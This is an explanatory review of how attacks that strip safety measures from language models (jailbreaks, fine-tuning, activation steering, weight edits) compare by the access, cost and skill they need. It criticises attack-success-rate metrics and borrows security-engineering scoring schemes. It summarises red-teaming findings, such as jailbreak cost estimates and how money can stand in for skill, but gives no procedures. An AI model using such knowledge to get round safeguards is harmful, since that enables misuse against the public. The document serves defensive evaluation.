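# Ranking attacks on AI safeguards by the access, cost and skill they require

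## What attacks remove a model's safeguards, and what does each require?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on so much writing that they can help with harmful work, such as making weapons or breaking into computers, as well as ordinary work. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. People have gotten around these safeguards by writing prompts that the model fails to refuse, retraining the model, interfering with its internal activity while it runs, or altering the stored numbers that make it up.

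Researchers usually compare these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts or harmful requests on which they judge an attack to have worked. That rate depends on how each study counts successes, and it doesn't measure who could carry out the attack. Another proposal is to compare attacks by what the attacker needs: access to the model, money and computing, time and expertise. Far fewer people can use an attack that requires a company's most closely guarded files, even if it always works, than a mediocre one that any account holder can try. This section describes what each attack requires but doesn't give instructions for carrying it out.

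### Where the safeguards sit

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of connected nodes. A weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Once training ends, the weights are a fixed file of numbers that is the same for every user and question. For the largest models, this file runs to terabytes. Activations are the temporary values that the model computes as an input passes through its layers, so they differ with each input.

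After its first and longest stage of training, a model has broad abilities but no built-in habit of refusing requests. Developers then adjust its weights through refusal training, which uses examples of refusals and rewards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists as a known weakness that this method changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place. An attacker therefore seldom has to teach the model anything harmful and only has to stop it from refusing. The exception is a model whose developers kept dangerous material out of the training data, because the attacker must also supply the missing knowledge.

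Outside filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that read the user's prompt or the model's answer and block what looks harmful. They are part of the product, not the model. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Providers can also run simple classifiers on the model's activations and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. None of these measures applies when someone runs the model by itself on their own machine.

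### The four kinds of attack

To show where each attack acts, we write the model as a function *f* with weights *θ* that maps an input *x* to an output *y* = *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*).

A jailbreak changes only the request, *x*. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) defines it as a reworked request, *x′*, that draws an unsafe answer where the plain request *x* draws a safe one, with *θ* unchanged. On a hosted system, the reworked request also has to get past any filters. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold for "most" varies between studies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the safety research group FAR.AI, required success on more than 75% of attempts in at least one of five domains of misuse.

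A fine-tuning attack trains a model further to change its weights, *θ*, so that it stops refusing requests or regains an ability that the developer withheld. The attacker supplies examples, and the training algorithm finds the new weights. Afterwards, the user can make a request directly, without a specially designed prompt. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most invasive of the attacks that use a model's internals, with deeper and more durable effects than any manipulation of prompts.

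Activation steering changes a model's activations without changing *x* or *θ*. It adds a vector *v*, a list of numbers usually fixed in advance, to the activations *h* at some layer, and the model continues from *h* + *v*. Removing *v* restores the original model. Steering is an ordinary engineering tool, but it can weaken safeguards as a side effect. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined steering that makes a model more willing to answer harmless questions or better at producing a required format. Such steering also made the model easier to jailbreak for outsiders who could send queries but could not see the activations or change the vector.

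A weight edit changes *θ* directly, by calculation rather than ordinary training. It is closely related to steering, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into edits of a model's components. In its safety tests, the edits were meant to make two small open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, refuse more often under attack. An attacker would use the same type of operation to make a model refuse less often. The edit is saved in the model's file, whereas someone has to apply a steering vector every time the model runs.

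### The ladder of access levels

The attacks available to an attacker depend on which parts of a model they can access. Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of openness, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public. Five access levels matter most for attacks, including one that an attacker gains by theft rather than through a release.

| Access level | What the attacker can touch | Attacks it makes possible |
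|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Messages typed into an application | Jailbreaks, mostly by hand |
| Programming interface (API) | Requests sent by code, often including standing instructions and earlier turns | Jailbreaks, automated and in bulk |
| Fine-tuning service | Training examples, which the provider's servers use to adjust the model | Jailbreaks; fine-tuning attacks that get past the provider's screening |
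| Downloaded weights | The parameters and activations of an open-weight model | All four kinds, on that model |
| Stolen weights | The parameters and activations of a hosted model | All four kinds, on that model |

The first three levels of the ranking cover attacks on hosted models, which users can reach only through the provider's servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

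An attacker who moves from a chat window to a programming interface can make more attempts and control more of the model's input, but gains no new kind of attack. Timm and colleagues divide that input into several regions, including the standing instructions, earlier turns and tool definitions. A person typing into a chat application mostly controls the latest message, while a programmer can often set the rest. FAR.AI's testers ran 1,500 candidate jailbreaks against each model, more than anyone would enter by hand. With either kind of access, the provider sees the traffic and can filter it, suspend the account or patch the weakness.

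A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. Google Cloud offers this for some of its Gemini models. The customer uploads labelled examples, and the service adjusts the model's weights to fit them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that providers screen users and datasets, and compare the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example of fine-tuning through an interface. OpenAI has since begun closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost the ability to start training jobs on 7 May 2026, those without recent use of a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers lose it on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned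 keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, the public can use steering and weight edits. Attackers also gain gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. This makes it much easier to search for jailbreaks automatically. Nobody monitors how the downloaded model is used, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues point out that an attacker may also use an open model to find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares.

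Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker the same powers over a model its developer meant to keep private. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, found that the thief would then need only the computing to run the model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of its architecture (how the model is structured), which the thief might infer from the weights. The theft itself is harder. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 ways to steal weights, and the RAND study considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation-states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights are easier to guard than know-how because they can be kept on a few secured servers. Even so, RAND knew of at least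 one irreversible leak of the weights of a model that was then among the best, and possibly a second.

A few trusted outsiders have access that fits none of these levels. Developers sometimes let independent evaluators test a model before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what these evaluators might receive, including a view of the model's activations and versions without harmlessness training. They acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could misuse this access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, one step short of full access, in which the evaluator can indirectly run arbitrary processes on a hosted model without copying its parameters. Someone with that access could steer the model.

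Most of the research literature describes access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but authors disagree about where the lines fall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query the model and observe its outputs without being able to inspect its internals. White-box access includes the internals, and grey-box access lies between. Some interfaces return the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word. *Addition by Subtraction* counts these as black-box information, *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, counts them as grey-box, and Wu and colleagues class the attacks that exploit them as white-box. *SoK* and Wu and colleagues also class fine-tuning as a white-box attack, Wu and colleagues because it requires access to the parameters, but Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access. A customer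 of a fine-tuning service has no direct access to the parameters, so when comparing attackers it is safer to name the specific access each one has than to use these labels.

### Access, cost and skill

Access is what the attacker can touch. Cost is what the attack uses up: money, computing and hours of work. Skill is what the attacker must already know how to do. People often run the three together under "difficulty", although they come apart in ordinary life. A caretaker with the master key to an office building can open the records room in seconds, free of charge and without training, but hardly anyone has the key. A bicycle chained to a railing in the street is within everybody's reach, yet few passers-by could pick the lock. (A power grinder would also do it, which puts money in the place of skill.)

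Misusing stolen weights is cheap once an attacker has the file, but almost nobody has it. Finding a new jailbreak for a well-defended chatbot requires only an account for access, but it takes great skill. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even among the candidates that experts had assembled.

The same tests show that attackers can sometimes make up for a lack of skill by spending more money. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks were universal, compared with 385 of 500 that experts assembled from the same techniques. A person without that expertise could find a universal jailbreak by paying for roughly twelve times as many trials. This works only where a random search finds something, and it found nothing for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

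### Discovery cost and reuse cost

Finding or developing an attack for the first time (its discovery cost) may take far more than applying one that somebody else has already found or packaged (its reuse cost). Timm and colleagues' estimate of about $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is a partial discovery cost, since it takes the group's toolkit of 67 techniques as given. Copying the resulting jailbreak would cost next to nothing.

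How long an attack stays easy to reuse depends on the type of model. Providers of hosted models patch attacks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues adapted published prompts instead of copying them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. A person who has fine-tuned or edited such a model can also share the result, and the next user then only has to download it and have a machine that can run it. Hosting sites can take these files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. They also observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. Lack of skill is much less of an obstacle when someone else has already done the work.

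An attack's access, cost and skill requirements together determine who can carry it out, which is the main reason to compare attacks by them. Developers already partly reason this way. The Frontier Model Forum recommends studying attackers' capabilities and resources to see which safeguards they could get around, and RAND sorts attackers into five categories by capacity, then assesses which thefts each could carry out. Security engineers in other fields combine time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment into a single rating called attack potential. Anyone using a single rating has to decide how much rare access counts relative to rare skill, and the answer depends on the attacker. An insider with little skill would find an attack that needs rare access easier than one that needs rare skill, while a skilled outsider would probably find the opposite.

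## Why is success rate a poor basis for comparing attacks?

To compute an attack success rate (ASR), researchers take a list of harmful requests and run the attack on each. A judge, which is usually a program and occasionally a person, then decides whether each response counts as a success. If the attack gets up to *K* tries at each of *n* requests, a common definition is:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one success in *K* tries) ÷ *n*

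The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the attack eventually worked, which can be far higher than the share of tries that worked. A study that allows one try per request and a study that allows a hundred may both report their result as the ASR.

### What a success rate estimates

Suppose a new jailbreak has an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% and an older one has 40%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. These percentages describe only the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new drug is better for patients in general means treating each percentage as an estimate of an underlying probability, which statisticians call an estimand. An ASR is also an estimate, so comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the probabilities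 they estimate are comparable.

A threat model determines what that probability is. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three parts:

- the success criterion, *s*, an exact rule for which responses count as harmful;
- the goal distribution, *D*, the range of harmful requests that the test list is supposed to represent;
- the conditions, *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

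Researchers must also choose how to combine several tries into one result per request. Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, no matter how many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

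Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others made an incoherent comparison. Huang's team attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, by varying its text-generation settings. They reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for GCG, an established attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request. With their own method, they drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but with GCG they drew only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

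To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, drawing 49 responses for every combination. The settings included temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from combining varied output with many tries.

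They also sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from Junjie Chu and others' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a complicated jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it barely beats repeating the plain request.

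### The arithmetic of retries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

If each try is independent, an attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, just over 50% in 35 and 87% in 100. One paper could therefore report 2% and another 87% for the same attack, and both would be right. The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A person typing into a chat window may give up after ten refusals, whereas a program can send a hundred requests unattended.

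The formula assumes that every request is equally easy to break and that one try has no effect on the next. Real requests vary in difficulty, and an average success rate of 2% can arise in several ways. The table shows three of them.

| How the 2% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance per try | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half have a 4% chance, half have none | 2% | 17% | 49% |
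| 2% always succeed, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average success rate per try, an attack succeeds on fewer requests after many tries if its chance of success varies between requests than if it is the same for all of them, because the attacker wastes tries on requests that will never work. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern in tests of leading models on 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every try fails fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, it usually fell much more slowly, following a power law, because some requests had a very small chance of success on each try.

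Researchers can still predict the effect of many tries if they estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to these chances. From 100 samples, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66, against 12.04 for a baseline method. The paper also reports that some models that look robust in ordinary tests quickly become less so when an attacker can make many tries in parallel.

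A try's chance of success can also depend on earlier tries. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal may do better on the twentieth try than on the first. A provider that suspends the account after the fifth try ends the sequence. Neither effect shows up in a test that sends the same prompt repeatedly to a model on the researcher's own machine.

### Judges and definitions of harm

Even with the same number of tries, the ASR depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results with three judges. The crudest counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, instructed to check whether the response refused and whether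 it was specific and convincing.

One of the eight attacks translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. It ranked first under the phrase list, at 96.0%, and last under Qwen3-30B, at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

Retries make the problem worse, since every extra response is another chance for the judge to count a failure as a success. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier, 50% by Qwen3-30B and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

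Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four automated judges against the majority verdict of human annotators on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the responses the annotators considered harmful, but it also flagged harmless ones. Three general-purpose language models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. Gao's figures imply an ASR for this set of 45% by the human verdict, 53% by the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% by the language models. Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions, so a better judge could come closer to the human verdict.

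A consistent judge would do less damage to comparisons if it made the same mistakes everywhere. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For a single try per request, the expected result is

ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

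Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, the measured success rate will be 46%. If those rates are 90% and 30% on the second model, the measured success rate will be 60%. The second model will look less safe, though the two are equally easy to break and the judge is equally accurate on both.

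Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Maksym Andriushchenko and others in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become unreliable when the attack, the model or the data changes. A judge validated on one kind of attack may therefore do poorly on another.

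Success rates also depend on which requests count as harmful, because getting a model to answer a request that its policy allows is little evidence that an attack works. The 160 requests in Chu's comparison were supposed to violate the usage policies of major providers, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

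Better judges would not entirely solve this. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues contrast language models with older image classifiers, where an attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Harmful text has no such clear test, and people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Providers also update hosted models without announcing it, so two teams that think they attacked the same model may have attacked different versions.

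### One message or a conversation

The length of the exchange can also change which model looks safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to earlier replies. They used 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

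| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 models and the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 was among the most resistant to single prompts but had the sixth-highest multi-turn rate. A buyer choosing between the two would pick GPT-5.4 based on single-turn rates alone, but Nova 2 Lite based on multi-turn rates alone.

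The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the extra turns may not account for the whole gap. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from Cisco's existing testing process without rechecking them, and they tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. These limits make the individual percentages less certain, but a single rate still can't rank models for every kind of attacker.

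### The jailbreak tax

A response can satisfy a good judge and still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much ability a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Since it is hard to grade bomb-making instructions, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers. They defined the tax as

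(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy.

The jailbreak tax measures how much less accurate a jailbroken model is than the same model before it learned to refuse. It counts only the questions that the jailbreak got the model to answer, which keeps it separate from the success rate.

The tax varied widely among the eight attacks Nikolić and colleagues tried. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 91%, from about 94% to about 8%. Fine-tuning the model to resume answering lowered its accuracy only slightly, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The researchers found no clear relationship between the tax and the success rate. On the biology questions, fine-tuning and PAIR got answers about equally often but had very different taxes.

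An attacker can tell when a model has refused but may not notice when its answer is wrong. Someone whose jailbreak is refused four times in five can try again. But if the jailbreak always produces fluent, mistaken answers, the attacker needs enough expertise to notice the mistakes, and someone with that expertise needed the model less to begin with.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of its own models, found that the jailbreak tax was clearly smaller for more capable models. The study ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. A year earlier, the tax had looked as if it might be a lasting protection, because Nikolić and colleagues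 (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as the 8-billion-parameter model under most attacks.

Much of the difference came from ciphers, which hide a request from filters by encoding it. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used one, and the weaker models often failed to decode the question. The choice of attacks may also explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study. All 28 jailbreaks were fixed templates or encodings, and unlike PAIR, none used a second model to rewrite the question. Rewriting a question can remove information that even a very capable model could not recover. The decline within Anthropic's study is harder to explain this way, because the study used the same jailbreaks on weaker and stronger models.

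Jailbreaks still make models less capable on some tasks. They reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions of recall, and in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues studied one family of models, used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and included many jailbreaks that no longer get past Anthropic's filters. However, the strongest attack in their set, an automated search for text that misleads the filters, got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and the evidence supports that advice for question answering.

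### What success rates are still good for

Success rates are still useful for some purposes. If two attacks use the same access and budget, and are tested on the same model and requests with the same judge, the one with the higher rate is the better choice, provided the judge's errors affect both about equally. A developer can also learn a lot about a new filter from whether it lowers the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. Even a single harmful response proves that a weakness exists, though it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

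Cost figures also depend on success rates. An attack that costs 5 cents a try and works 2% of the time takes 50 tries on average to succeed once, for a total of $2.50. Breaking most of a list of requests costs even more, since some requests take more tries than others. FAR.AI's estimate of about $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 likewise depends on its threshold of 75% success. A stricter threshold would cost at least as much to meet, and might be impossible to meet at any price.

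Researchers could therefore keep reporting the success rate but add more detail about how it was obtained. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries. In their own tests on one model, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate of 64% when it could produce up to 25 responses, compared with 32% for an attack that wraps requests in science fiction and could produce only one. When each could produce at most five responses, the science-fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. For this second comparison, the researchers also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

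*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for reporting results across many versions of an attack. The success rate of the best version describes an attacker who uses only that version, which is a legitimate threat model. But a defender also has to worry about requests that succeed only with other versions, and may miss them by patching against the published one.

These proposals mostly concern prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, because such attacks need a different experimental setup. Their reasoning probably applies to these attacks too, since access and resources are among the conditions in any threat model, but they did not work out how. The difficulty is that jailbreaking a hosted model may take effort on every request, while fine-tuning an open-weight model takes most of the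 effort before the first request. A success rate per request leaves out that earlier work, so it favours the fine-tuning attack even when the jailbreak would have taken much less effort for a person who wanted a single answer.

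## How do security engineers rate the difficulty of an attack?

Security engineers start with threat modelling, which means identifying who might attack a system, what means they have and what they want to achieve. Schneier argued in *Attack Trees* (1999) that "security" has no meaning unless you also ask questions like "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" For example, a safe that takes ten minutes to break into is secure against a burglar who has only five.

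Researchers who study attacks on AI usually describe the attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared these descriptions with industry practice by surveying 271 people who build or run AI systems. They looked at the six attacks that researchers study most, including poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries). All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they really did. For example, they assumed attackers could alter a large share of the training data or send a very large number of queries, when companies often restricted both.

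The survey excluded people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so its finding about queries doesn't apply to public chatbots. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot many requests, as FAR.AI's testers did. The survey does show how easily researchers can misjudge an attack's difficulty by assuming the attacker already has something a real attacker would have to obtain. Grosse and colleagues also want researchers to assess costs, because attackers won't carry out an attack that costs more than they gain from it.

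### Attack potential

Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories test the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. When a laboratory finds a working attack, it rates the effort the attack required, which the standard calls attack potential. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) divides this effort into five factors and gives points for each.

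| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | General skill with this type of product and attack | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this product's design | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
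| Window of opportunity | How long the attacker needs the product, and how many samples | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Expertise and knowledge of the target are separate because an expert in attacking chips may never have seen the target chip's design. Information about the target can be restricted, meaning the developer shares it with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, sensitive, meaning only particular teams have it, or critical, meaning only a few people can see it.

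The window of opportunity counts as easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten samples. It counts as difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. If the window is too short for the attack to work, as when an attack takes two weeks and the key changes every week, the laboratory treats the attack as impossible instead of giving it points.

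Standard equipment includes anything the attacker can easily buy or download. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted or very expensive. Time, expertise and equipment can partly replace one another, since an expert or a better tool may save months of work.

Common Criteria also counts motivation as part of attack potential, but the table has no points for it. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and equipment, which the other factors already cover. It is also hard to judge from someone's motivation how likely they are to attack.

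The laboratory adds the points and looks up the total in a table of bands. The last column below gives the bands for smart cards, which have their own points table.

| Total | Attack potential required | Strongest attacker the product resists | Smart-card total for the same resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 0–15 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | 16–20 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 |
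| 20–24 | High | Moderate | 25–30 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | 31 or more |

Suppose an expert learns to recover the secret key from a type of bank card by measuring its chip's power use. The expert spends three weeks practising on other cards of the same type, using public documents and specialised measuring equipment, and then needs the victim's card for a few hours. The general table gives 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for the window of opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total of 15 means the attack requires Moderate potential. The card would pass an evaluation against Enhanced-Basic attackers and fail one against Moderate attackers.

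The methodology's worked example is a person guessing someone else's PIN at a terminal. If the PIN has four different digits and can't be a simple sequence such as 3456, there are 5,026 possibilities. The terminal allows five guesses every five minutes, so the attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The attack takes no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, and its total score in the example is 1 point. Going by the table, the total should probably be 2, with one point for taking more than a day and one for the "easy" access assumed in the example. The result is also described as too low for a Basic rating, although the Basic band starts at 0. Neither discrepancy changes the outcome, because a product fails if any attack below 10 points succeeds against it.

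### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general methodology gives a single score that covers both finding an attack and carrying it out. Smart-card evaluators score the two separately, because the risk to card users changes once someone publishes a working method. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules. The identification phase covers creating the attack and showing that it works. The exploitation phase covers repeating it on another card, and evaluators assume that a different person does this by following the first attacker's written instructions. The scores for the two phases correspond closely to discovery cost and reuse cost.

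Each phase has its own point values. Needing an expert adds 5 points in identification and 4 in exploitation. A task that takes most of a day adds 1 point in identification but 3 in exploitation, so time spent repeating an attack raises the score more than time spent discovering it.

In the bank card example, identification scores 11: 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. If a proficient person with the same equipment can then repeat the attack in a few hours, exploitation scores 9: 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total is 20, so the card resists only Basic attackers. Under the general methodology, the same card resisted Enhanced-Basic attackers.

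Some attacks take no effort to repeat. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, the instructions can include the key, and the exploitation phase generally gets no points. Inventing a new technique also stops counting toward the rating after a date that the certification body sets, so a card's rating can fall even though the card has not changed.

Evaluators assume the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything. ENISA acknowledges that this isn't always realistic, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. Adding the points for identification and exploitation also hides how easy an attack is to repeat once its method is public. An attack with 18 points for identification and 2 for exploitation has the same total as one with 10 for each, but far more people could repeat the first.

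Evaluators now use the smart-card method on products it was not designed for, partly because there are few accepted alternatives. O'Donoghue (2026) describes the resulting problems in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. He chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips. The method focuses on physical attacks, but most attacks on connected devices are remote, and manufacturers can regularly patch these devices. It also assumes that losing one key may compromise a whole class of products. Many newer devices have unique keys, so an attack on one is catastrophic only if the attacker can easily repeat it on others.

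The method also accounts poorly for attacks that combine several weaknesses. O'Donoghue's example is an attack on the protected area of a phone chip that relied on four vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 identification points. ENISA's rules score the whole attack once rather than scoring each step. If one expert with standard equipment took two months to find all four, the identification score would be 11, only a few points more than for a single vulnerability. This may understate the difficulty, since O'Donoghue reports that most vulnerabilities can't be exploited and that successful remote attacks on such chips are rare. His group also lists AI agents as a new factor in estimating how long an attack takes.

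### Rating the weakness, the route or the attacker

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. The security company Rapid7 (2023) lists five metrics in version 4.0 that describe how easily someone can exploit a vulnerability:

- attack vector: whether the attacker can work from anywhere on the network, or needs to be on a neighbouring network, on the machine itself or physically present;
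- attack complexity: low or high, depending on whether the attacker has to get around protective measures;
- attack requirements: whether the attack works only under certain conditions in the target's set-up;
- privileges required: whether the attacker already needs no account rights, low ones or high ones;
- user interaction: whether a victim has to do nothing, take part passively or actively do something.

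CVSS version 4.0 separated attack requirements from attack complexity because a single choice between low and high was causing problems, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Unlike attack potential, CVSS has separate metrics for whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's cooperation. But none of the five metrics measures time, money or expertise, so a vulnerability that took a team a year to find can get the same ratings as one that a student found in an afternoon. This makes sense because CVSS is mainly meant to help organisations decide which known vulnerabilities to fix.

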